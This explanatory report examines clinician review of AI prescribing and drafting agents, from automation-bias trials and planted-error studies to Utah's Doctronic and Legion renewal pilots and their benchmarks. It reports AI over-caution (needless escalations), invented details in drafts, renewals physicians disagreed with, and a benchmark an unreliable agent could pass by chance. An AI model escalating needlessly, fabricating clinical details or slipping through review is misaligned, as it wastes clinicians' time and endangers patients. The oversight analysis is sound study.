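LaRocco and colleagues know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing. It took place at a hospital for blood diseases in Tianjin, China, and was published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. The patients had received transplants of blood-forming cells from partly matched donors. The donor's immune cells can then attack the patient's organs, a sometimes fatal condition called graft-versus-host disease. The hospital tried to prevent severe cases with ruxolitinib, a drug that dampens the immune system.

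The algorithm, daGOAT, is a risk model, not a language model. *Dynamic forecasting of severe acute graft-versus-host disease after transplantation* explains how it works. Each patient's score is the sum of a contribution from facts known around the time of the transplant and one from each measurement over the past 14 days. How much a measurement counts can depend on how long ago the transplant was. A higher score means severe disease is more likely in the next 14 days.

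The risk level determined the prescription. According to BiotechHunter's *Prevention of Severe Acute Graft-versus-host Disease in Adult Patients*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, patients at moderate risk took 2.5 mg of ruxolitinib twice a day until at least day 60 after the transplant, while those at low risk received only the usual preventive drugs. Doctors could halve the dose or stop the drug if a patient's white blood cells fell too low.

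*A prospective, single-arm clinical trial of prevention of severe acute graft-versus-host disease*, the protocol from the Institute of Hematology & Blood Diseases Hospital, describes a trial with no control group. Its results can only be compared with those of patients outside the trial, whose health or care may have been different. If fewer trial patients became severely ill, the reason could be the drug, better care or the algorithm's choice of whom to treat, and this design can't separate their effects.

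Syfrah lists another trial of daGOAT that does have a control group, which receives standard prevention without extra drugs. This trial can show whether the algorithm and ruxolitinib together help patients. It could show whether the algorithm chooses better than doctors only if the doctors in the control group were free to prescribe the drug themselves.

*Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology* reports that most physicians and patients agreed to let the algorithm prescribe, though they could modify or decline its prescriptions. This shows that they accepted the arrangement, but it is weaker evidence that the doctors would have made the same decisions, because a doctor who had doubts but saw no strong reason to object may also have accepted a prescription. Measuring how often doctors agree with the algorithm would require them to record their own choice before seeing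 its choice. In *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons*, the trial's researchers call it a proof of concept and want tests in other clinical settings before anyone generalises from it.

### A veto and an approval

If a clinician does nothing, an order that needs approval stays a draft, but an order that the clinician can only veto goes ahead and the patient gets the drug. A veto protects the patient as well as approval does only if a clinician is certain to look before the first dose or can stop the treatment before it does any harm.

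A transplant ward comes close to meeting both conditions. Specialists see the patients often and measure their blood counts, and the treatment lasts for weeks. A doctor who objects on the second day can stop ruxolitinib after the patient has taken only a few small tablets. *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, by the same research group, describes daGOAT as "autonomous conditional". This suggests that the doctors' power to decline worked more like approval than "autonomous" implies.

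In an ordinary clinic, a veto protects patients much less. If an agent sends a penicillin prescription for an allergic patient, the first tablet can cause a reaction. The breathless patient could collect three months of ramipril within the hour. A doctor who vetoed the renewal that evening would have to reach her by phone and persuade her not to take it.

In the trial, the algorithm also decided only each patient's risk level. Its developers had already fixed the drug, the group of patients and the treatment for each level. This resembles a protocol that doctors approved beforehand, so the trial is poor evidence for letting an agent choose among thousands of drugs for anyone who writes in.

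### The cost in clinicians' time

The strongest practical argument against making draft orders wait for a clinician is that most of them are fine. A doctor who signs eighty routine renewals and tests a day has less time for sick patients, and a patient whose renewal waits over a long weekend may run out of tablets. Clinics can reduce both problems without letting the agent sign.

A doctor can review low-risk drafts of the same kind as a group. For example, the doctor reviews all the ramipril renewals together, with the latest blood pressure, potassium and kidney result in the same place for each patient, and signs each one separately. Patients with a new symptom, an abnormal result or a missing value are taken out of the group first. A wrong draft is easy to miss among thirty that look alike, so groups of ten are probably safer than groups of fifty.

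Another is an order under a protocol that a clinician has approved in advance. A protocol for yearly kidney and potassium tests might cover adults who have taken the same dose for a year, had normal results last time, have had no test for eleven months and report no new symptoms. The agent finds the patients who qualify and, where the law allows, a nurse confirms and releases the order. The breathless patient doesn't qualify, so her test goes to the doctor.

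Suppose a clinic gets 100 drafts a day: 40 yearly tests, 40 renewals for patients without new symptoms, and 20 that need more thought. Suppose also that the doctor needs 1.5 minutes per draft when handling them one at a time and half a minute when handling them in a group, and that the nurse needs half a minute per draft. These times are invented, and a clinic should measure its own.

| Design | Doctor's time a day | Nurse's time a day |
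|---|---|---|
| Every draft on its own | 150 minutes | None |
| Tests and renewals in groups | 70 minutes | None |
| Tests under a protocol, renewals in groups | 50 minutes | 20 minutes |

On these assumptions, grouping saves the doctor 80 minutes, and the protocol saves another 20. A clinic should therefore start with grouping, which needs no new rules and still has a doctor look at every order. The protocol is worth adding if doctors are scarcer than nurses or if many patients miss their tests because nobody orders them.

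A clinic can use the rule for pauses (R/H, the time a review takes divided by the harm an error does, both in minutes) to help decide which orders suit a protocol. If a needless blood test wastes 30 minutes, a half-minute review is worthwhile only when more than about 1.7% of the tests are wrong. If a wrong renewal could do harm that the clinic counts as equal to 10,000 minutes, the review is worthwhile at an error rate of 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Yearly tests are therefore good candidates for a protocol, while renewals should stay with someone who can prescribe. Tests still carry some risk, because a slightly abnormal result can lead to more tests that the patient never needed.

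Much of a protocol can also run without a language model. In one MedAgentBench task, the agent must order a new HbA1c test, which measures average blood sugar, if the last one is more than a year old. Ordinary code can compare the dates. The agent is more useful for checking whether the patient's message mentions a symptom that rules out the protocol.

Every few months, the clinicians who approved the protocol should check how many tests it produced, how many were unnecessary, and whether anyone received one despite having a new symptom. If a drug's monitoring advice changes, the protocol has to stop until they revise it, because the agent would otherwise keep proposing the old test for every patient who qualifies.

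## Whether clinician approval catches the agent's errors

A clinician's approval protects the patient only if the clinician notices the errors in the draft. When researchers have planted errors, doctors have often missed them, including doctors who had taken a course on the weaknesses of AI.

### Wrong advice and trained doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual reference sources.

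Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group a doctor was in then scored the diagnoses the doctor considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Doctors offered error-free ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% on average, and those offered some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of the first group's cases and 76.1% of the second's. The loss on the flawed cases was probably larger than these averages suggest, because half of the second group's cases came with correct advice. Also, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians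 Wrong*.

The trial shows that wrong AI advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because all the doctors had taken it, or whether they would have done better on their own, because the trial had no group without AI.

### Planted errors in patient messages

A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues more closely resembles how a clinician reviews an agent's drafts. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelt a drug name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

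In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed four AI-generated drafts that contained errors. At least 13 doctors (65%) missed each error. The average doctor missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor caught all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each wrong draft unedited, so at least another 20% must have edited it but left the error in. A clinic therefore can't assume that an edited draft has been properly checked.

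Only five doctors flagged the child's case. The draft gave general advice about stomach viruses and contained nothing obviously false to correct. To spot the problem, doctors had to think of an illness that the draft didn't mention, much as the doctor renewing ramipril has to think of a missing heart trace.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use. The researchers suggest that the many correct drafts made the doctors less watchful. If so, doctors in a clinic may miss a larger share of errors, because far fewer than four in 18 drafts should be wrong there. But doctors may also take more care with patients they know. The study included only 20 doctors and four errors, which is too few to estimate a miss rate that would apply elsewhere.

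### Errors that reviewers catch

Clinician review works much better on some documents than on others. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was in the room remembers what the patient said, so a wrong word is likely to stand out. Omissions may be particularly hard to spot, according to the same paper.

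In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, but the least experienced left it in. The audit also found six omissions, but these probably mattered little, because doctors writing the same notes by hand left out the same item 21 times out of 36.

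Clinicians also reject many drafts in everyday use. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting who sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the AI draft in 58% of cases, and kept more than a tenth of its text in only about a quarter of all messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise reports that use of drafts was low in live pilots and that nearly all drafts needed edits. But clumsy drafts are easier to reject than the ones in Biro's simulation, which were dangerous because they read well.

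### Two hundred drafts a day

Suppose an agent produces N drafts a day, a share e of them is wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones. The number that gets through is:

N × e × (1 − c)

If clinicians review 200 drafts a day, 4% of the drafts are wrong, and the clinicians catch 60% of those, they miss about three wrong drafts a day (200 × 0.04 × 0.4). At 90 seconds per draft, the review takes five hours.

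The table shows what happens when these assumptions change. In the last two rows, 120 drafts leave the clinician's queue, for example because they fall under a protocol clinicians approved in advance. Nobody catches the errors in those drafts. The catch rates at different speeds are invented, except for the 33%, which comes from the simulation with patient messages.

| Situation | Drafts reviewed | Time per draft | Wrong drafts caught | Wrong drafts that get through | Clinicians' time |
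|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 200 | 90 seconds | 60% | 3.2 | 5 hours |
| Catch rate from the simulation | 200 | 90 seconds | 33% | 5.3 | 5 hours |
| Half the time | 200 | 45 seconds | 40% | 4.8 | 2.5 hours |
| Twice the drafts in the same time | 400 | 45 seconds | 40% | 9.6 | 5 hours |
| Fewer stops, with 1 wrong draft among the 120 | 80 | 3 minutes | 80% | 2.4 | 4 hours |
| Fewer stops, with the 120 taken out at random | 80 | 3 minutes | 80% | 5.4 | 4 hours |

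Fewer stops can therefore be safer, but only if the clinic removes the right ones. On these assumptions, fewer wrong drafts get through if the 120 contain fewer than two of the day's eight wrong ones, an error rate below about 1.7%. A clinic has to measure that rate before it removes a stop. It also has to consider how harmful the errors are, since one wrong renewal can do more harm than several needless blood tests.

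Clinicians catch 4.8 wrong drafts in five hours of review, or about one per hour. That hour is worth spending to stop a draft that recommends bed rest and fluids for a child with ketoacidosis, but it is hard to justify for a draft that gives the wrong parking instructions.

Making the agent more accurate helps more than improving clinicians' review. If only 0.4% of drafts were wrong, 0.8 errors a day would get through even if clinicians caught none, compared with 3.2 under the starting assumptions. Clinicians would probably become less watchful as errors became rarer, but patients would still be safer.

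The 90 seconds may be realistic for a routine order, but not for a reply to a patient. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that AI drafts saved clinicians at New York University about 20 seconds per message. If 20 seconds is 7%, a reply takes nearly five minutes without a draft and about four and a half with one, so 200 replies with drafts would take almost 15 hours. Patient Care Online (2026) reports that Dartmouth research on 146,000 portal conversations found that drafts often needed editing, although a new training method reduced the editing by 26%. The team has yet to study how much time doctors spend on those edits, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

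### Claims denied in 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a claims review system, PXDX, that let the company's doctors deny claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Cigna had adopted the system more than a decade earlier, long before AI agents.

Cigna doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in bulk over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to Becker's in *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. A former Cigna doctor told reporters, "We literally click and submit," and said 50 denials took about ten seconds.

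Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to "accelerate payment of claims for certain routine screenings" by automatically approving correctly coded claims. The company told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and repeatedly declined to answer further questions. Members of Cigna's health plans later sued in California, accusing the company of failing to review claims in a "thorough, fair, and objective" way, according to The Hospitalist.

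If the reporting is right, a doctor formally made every decision, and Cigna's lawyers had cleared the system in advance. A clinic could unintentionally end up in the same position just by giving clinicians more drafts than they can read and a button that signs many at once.

### A system that withholds its advice

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a more careful design from Google. The system, g-AMIE, interviews a patient by text but leaves the diagnosis and treatment plan to a physician. It first takes the patient's history, then asks questions that help distinguish the most likely illnesses, and finally summarises the conversation for the patient to correct. A second agent checks every reply for individual medical advice and, if necessary, rewrites it before the patient sees it.

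The system then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. The physician sees the full conversation, the note and the message side by side. She can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no diagnosis until the physician has decided.

Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. In each case, the patient was interviewed separately by g-AMIE (an AI system), an early-career doctor, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, none of which could give advice. Experienced physicians reviewed the results without knowing whether a person or g-AMIE had done the interview, and other physicians graded the outcome.

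The reviewers sent g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. In automated grading, g-AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the early-career doctors and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Review took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. The system also mostly stayed within its limits. The graders found no medical advice in 90% of its interviews and nothing that was definitely advice in the other 10%.

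The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases, made them worse in 13 and left their quality unchanged in 43. The graders judged that the reviewers had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. But the reviewers consistently corrected details the system had invented, and their edits improved its follow-up recommendations.

Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations for the poor edits. The reviewers had no special training for the task, could not contact the patient themselves, and may have disagreed with the graders about what makes a good note. Many of their edits only shortened the system's long text. The study involved no real patients, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for it. The study supports withholding advice until a physician has decided, but provides little evidence that the physician's changes make a diagnosis more accurate.

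### The case for AI without a doctor

Some studies suggest that a model can do better alone than a doctor who uses it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half of them use a language model. Access to the model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, with a wide confidence interval of 2 to 30 points. In a more recent study in *Science*, a model outperformed physicians on several clinical tasks, according to DHInsights' *AI vs. physicians* (2026).

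Reviewers can introduce errors as well as correct them. In the example with 200 drafts, 192 are right and reviewers correct 4.8 of the other 8. If they also make more than 4.8 of the 192 right drafts wrong, or 2.5%, more drafts are wrong after review than before. The more accurate the agent, the fewer right drafts reviewers can change to wrong ones before review adds more errors than it removes. In the Google study, reviewers worsened about three diagnoses for each one they improved.

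But counting errors this way treats them all as equal. A reviewer who makes five notes slightly worse and notices one missed heart attack has done far more good than harm. The written cases in such tests also come with much of the information already collected, whereas an agent in a clinic may never learn that a patient gets breathless on the stairs. Peter Brodeur, speaking for the *Science* study's researchers, said, "In no way are we advocating that AI is ready to replace physicians." The researchers want trials that follow patients.

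Other evidence suggests that doctors can gain from AI. In *Better Together*, Mitchell (2025) reports a randomised trial in which doctors with access to a chatbot spent more time on cases and made safer decisions than doctors without one. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues argue that early studies treated AI as a tool rather than an active collaborator, and that how it fits into the doctor's work now matters more than whether its suggestions are good.

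The argument for using AI alone is therefore a good reason to change how clinicians review its drafts, but only a weak reason to end their review. A clinic can ask reviewers to briefly explain any change to a diagnosis or treatment, and to change wording only if it could mislead the patient. If a reviewer's changes are wrong more often than the AI's drafts, that reviewer needs training or different cases.

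### Remedies for careless approval

The remedy with the most direct evidence is a warning next to the doubtful draft. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three of them. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and traffic light for its advice on each case. Each rating was an average from three AI models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

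This preprint doesn't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The cues may also do harm when the rating models make the same mistake as the agent, because a green light on a wrong draft encourages the doctor to skip checking it. A clinic that uses ratings should therefore check some green drafts as carefully as the red ones.

The Google study offers some support for showing the source data beside the draft. Its reviewers could see the whole conversation, and they consistently corrected invented details. But showing the source data also makes reviewing take longer, and the reviewers found g-AMIE's notes hard work because they contained so much text. For a renewal, the patient's message, the latest blood pressure and two laboratory values are probably enough, with the rest a click away.

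When the agent has no good basis for a recommendation, it can show the patient's data without one. Nearly half of the prescribers in the survey by LaRocco and colleagues preferred this for unfamiliar patients. The trial by Qazi and colleagues gives indirect support, because doctors did worse when some of the advice was wrong. But the trial had no group that received no advice, so it can't show how much withholding the advice would have helped.

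Clinicians could also record their own decision before seeing the agent's draft. The doctor handling the breathless patient would read the patient's message and choose "renew", "change" or "see the patient first". If the doctor chooses "see the patient first" and the agent has drafted a renewal, the doctor will see that they disagree. This should weaken automation bias because the doctor has no suggestion to accept when deciding. However, it adds time to every draft, and after a hundred renewals the doctor may click "renew" out of habit. Clinics should try it first on messages with new symptoms, and compare the errors that get through with and without it.

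Planted test errors are useful mainly for measurement. The simulations show that planted errors can reveal what doctors miss, but they don't show that regular tests make doctors more careful. If a clinic inserts one wrong draft for every 50 real ones, a reviewer with 200 drafts a day sees 40 in two working weeks. If she catches 24, her catch rate is 60%, though with so few tests the true rate could be from about 45% to 74%. The planted drafts should include omissions as well as wrong doses. The software must cancel each planted draft as soon as it is signed, so that it never reaches a pharmacy, and tell the reviewer immediately. Clinicians should know that the tests exist and that the results won't be used to punish them, or they will spend their effort on spotting the tests.

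Less evidence supports any particular limit on how many drafts a clinician reviews. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study reviewed only 18 drafts and still missed most errors, so a limit alone won't solve the problem. Without one, though, clinicians have to read faster whenever the queue grows. A clinic can base its limit on the time a careful review takes. At 90 seconds per draft, a clinician can review 40 in an hour, and any further drafts wait for another clinician or another hour. Grouping items for review, as with the ramipril renewals, doesn't remove the need for a limit.

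Software can track review times and rejection rates with almost no extra work. If the median review time for a prescription is three seconds, clinicians are not reading what they approve. Rejection rates are harder to interpret, because clinicians' habits differ widely. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* analysed 960 AI-written notes and found that doctors left 14.9% of them unedited. Some doctors changed an average of 1.9% of the words and others as much as 69.3%. The median share of words changed was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% among ear, nose and throat doctors.

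A clinic should count a reviewer's serious corrections rather than the number of words she changes. If 4% of drafts contain a serious error and she catches 60% of those, she should correct 2.4% of all drafts. The chance that she approves 125 in a row without a serious correction is then just under 5%. At 200 drafts a day, a run that long takes less than a day, and it is a reason to talk with her. She may be skimming, or the agent may have improved. Planting a few errors and checking whether she catches them will help the clinic tell which.

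### Liability for errors nobody could see

Clinicians object that approving an agent's actions makes them answerable for its mistakes. The German physicians and nurses interviewed by Mache and colleagues also expected this. LaRocco and colleagues warn that clinicians may be held responsible by default for AI actions they have no real way to check. They suggest dividing responsibility by the type of uncertainty. If several treatments were defensible, responsibility would rest more naturally with the clinician who chose among them. It would rest with the developer if the agent lacked experience with similar patients and failed to detect this.

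The objection is fair when the doctor can't see the error on the screen. If she sees only a summary that leaves out the patient's mention of the stairs, she has to suspect an omission and look for the original message, which she is unlikely to do eighty times a day. The clinic should therefore record what was on the screen when the doctor signed, as well as who signed.

Some visible errors are still easy to miss. When at least 13 of 20 doctors miss the same error, it is hard to argue that another doctor who misses it was unusually careless, although a court may still expect more of her. But if the person who signs had no responsibility for errors, she would have less reason to read the draft.

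Managers share responsibility for the errors clinicians miss because they decide how long a clinician has for each draft. If they assign 400 drafts to a five-hour shift, each draft gets 45 seconds. Before asking anyone to approve drafts, the clinic should put in writing the time allowed per draft and the measured share of errors that clinicians catch at that speed.

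## Utah's test of prescription renewals with less physician review

If clinicians' approval takes this much time and still lets errors through, clinics will want to know when they can skip it. Utah is testing this in pilots for prescription renewals. They are the main real-world example of a regulator planning to lift, in stages, a requirement that AI wait for a clinician's approval.

Utah announced the first pilot on 6 January 2026 with Doctronic, a telehealth company. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the patient confirms her identity on a website, and a chatbot asks about her prescriptions and medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If the chatbot finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy. Otherwise, it transfers her to a doctor who works for Doctronic.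 In the pilot's first phase, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes out, although Fortune (2026) reported at launch that there was "no doctor required".

### Whether a renewal is administrative

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the state's Department of Commerce, runs the pilots. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, its web page about the agreement, the office calls renewals "the kind of administrative work that often slows down clinics". Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical board disagreed in a letter of 20 April. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", because someone has to adjust doses, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the drug still works. The board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and asked the state to suspend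 it.

By the sorting test, the board is right that a renewal needs medical judgement, and some of the state's own statements support this. The Utah Department of Commerce's press release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), presents the programme as letting AI "legally participate in medical decision-making". Officials wrote in the department's reply to the board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that the agent must carry out an assessment that "mirrors human clinical decision-making", which booking a room would not require.

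But a clinician may not always need to approve every renewal. Hospitals' standing orders already let nurses start some treatments under rules that doctors approved in advance. Utah's stronger argument is that renewals for stable patients on low-risk drugs could work similarly, if a trial shows that the agent applies the rules reliably. Because a doctor was still reviewing every decision, the state refused to suspend the pilot.

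### What the agent may renew

The agreement covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract. Doctronic's agent may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances, and the list also excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

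The state has since removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms but can cause dangerous ones. At a meeting in March, board members had objected to particular drugs on the list, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

The agent must hand a case to a physician if the information conflicts, the case exceeds the agreed limits on complexity, or the drug may be causing the patient a problem. These triggers appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which cover all the state's pilots. The patient can ask for a human without giving a reason, and the pharmacist can send a renewal back to a physician. After a limited number of refills, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.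 The agreement signed by the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) requires the company to tell the patient, before any questions about the prescription, that she is dealing with generative AI.

Every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, who approves it either directly or, in the office's words, "through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". In the later phases, a renewal can therefore carry the name of a physician who didn't see it before the patient received it.

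### Three phases of review

In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In phase two, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after it is sent to the pharmacy. In phase three, the agent renews prescriptions on its own and clinicians check random samples. The company needs the state's permission to move from phase one to phase two.

The state has tightened the condition for that move. According to its FAQ, the whole pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions, an average of little more than one for each of the 192 drugs. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions. This is an improvement, because a good record with cholesterol tablets is poor evidence about heart drugs. But a group can still contain drugs with very different risks.

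Legion Health, a mental health company, has a narrower agreement with clearer benchmarks. Its agent renews maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must pass the patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. According to a Utah Department of Commerce briefing, a physician reviews the first 250 requests before any renewal goes out and must agree with the agent in more than 98% of them. The next 1,000 are reviewed after the renewals go out, and agreement must exceed 99%. After that, clinicians check a random sample every month.

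### What 98% agreement proves

Agreement above 98% on 250 requests means at most 4 disagreements, since 5 would be exactly 98%. Four disagreements are 1.6% of the sample, but the true rate could be higher, because these 250 requests may by chance have produced fewer disagreements than usual.

The upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval is the true rate p at which 4 or fewer disagreements would have only a 2.5% chance. The chance of exactly k disagreements in n requests is

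C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of n. Adding the results for k = 0 to 4 with n = 250, and setting the total to 0.025, gives a p of about 4.0%. The 3/n rule for spot checks does the same job for samples without errors, with a slightly looser cut-off.

| Legion's stage | Most disagreements allowed | Share of the sample | True rate could be as high as | Disagreements per 10,000 renewals at that rate |
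|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 250 requests | 4 | 1.6% | 4.0% | 400 |
| Next 1,000 requests | 9 | 0.9% | 1.7% | 170 |

The first benchmark is also fairly easy to pass by luck. An agent with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass about 13% of the time, and one with a 2% rate would pass 44% of the time. The second stage would probably catch the 3% agent, but by then about 30 patients would have received a renewal the reviewer disagreed with.

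Dangerous renewals may be too rare to appear in either stage. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, there is a 78% chance that the first 250 contain none and a 29% chance that all 1,250 contain none.

### Why agreement is not safety

A disagreement with the physician isn't always the agent's mistake, and the two can agree because both are wrong. As in triage, a high overall agreement rate can also hide errors in the few cases that matter. If physicians should refuse only 1% of requests, an agent that renewed every prescription would pass Legion's first benchmark in about nine out of ten attempts. A clinic should therefore separately count how many of the requests that should be refused the agent stops, and add test requests of this kind to the queue if there are too few to measure.

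Automation bias can also raise the agreement rate if physicians see the agent's recommendation before deciding, and a reviewer who works for the company may feel some pressure to agree.

Missing data are the hardest problem to solve with more reviews. According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, the company verifies a patient's prescription history through Surescripts, a national prescription network, and uses a drug database to screen for interactions, allergies and contraindications. In *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) note that public materials don't show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write, as quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The article cites levothyroxine, for the thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan,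 for heart failure, as drugs on the list that need blood tests for safe use.

If the patient's potassium has risen to a dangerous level and neither the agent nor the reviewer can see the result, both will approve the renewal, and their decisions will count as agreement. The breathless patient's symptom might be missed in the same way. If she mentions getting breathless on the stairs, the agent should send her to a doctor. But if she blames her age and reports no side effects, the agent would have little reason to stop, though her own doctor might notice something in her notes.

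The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026 considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing electronic record, and compares the information available in the pilot with what clinicians across the United States usually have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair because a telehealth doctor who has never met the patient may not have her full record either. But it shows only that the agent may be no worse informed than that doctor. For drugs that need monitoring, a clinic could make the agent pause unless the record contains a recent result.

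### What Doctronic's results show

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%. According to Origo's Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, physicians considered 69% of the escalations justified and 31% over-cautious.

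| Out of 100 requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal (72) | About 66 | About 6 |
| Agent escalated (28) | About 19 | About 9, judged over-cautious |

The six renewals in the top row matter most for safety, because in phase three they would reach the pharmacy unless a physician happened to sample them. They make up 9% of recommended renewals, more than four times the disagreement rate Legion is allowed. A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the renewal would have harmed the patient, since the physician may only have wanted a blood test first. After about three months, the office reported no serious safety incidents and said the disagreements it had seen carried at most "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit.

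The nine needless escalations take up doctors' time and slow the service, but they leave patients no worse off than an ordinary renewal would. A company that tries to reduce them may approve more bad renewals. The state says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. Before launch, the company told the state that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. Its top diagnosis matched in only 81% of cases, according to Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026), so the AI and the physicians must sometimes have agreed on the treatment but not on the diagnosis. The 91% from actual renewals is a better guide to how the AI handles renewals.

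Later figures are harder to interpret. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained data that Doctronic had reported to the state, and KUER, a public radio station, published them on 22 October. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests from January to September. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. Doctronic claims 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events.

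The 600 renewals and the earlier 72% probably have different denominators. If the agent still recommended renewal in 72% of the cases it fully assessed, 600 renewals would mean about 830 assessed cases. The other 1,500 or so requests would then have ended before a full assessment, perhaps because the drug wasn't on the list, the agent couldn't verify the prescription, or the patient gave up.

The agent may have improved, which would explain the rise from 91% to 97% agreement. But if the 97% covers the whole period and uses the same measure, at most a third of the renewals can date from the first five months, even if physicians agreed with every later one. Alternatively, the company may count a disagreement only when two physicians object. Thirteen such disagreements out of 600 would be 2.2%, or about 98% agreement, close to the company's figure. Both explanations are guesses, and there may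 be others. The state can settle the matter by publishing the counts behind each percentage. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's results for the state.

### Which phase the pilot is in

The Doctronic pilot appears to have remained in phase one through October 2026. The company told the Associated Press in July that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but Origo reported in October that a doctor still had to approve every renewal. The number of renewals is consistent with this, since fewer than 600 had been completed by September, so at most two groups of medicines can have reached 250 renewals.

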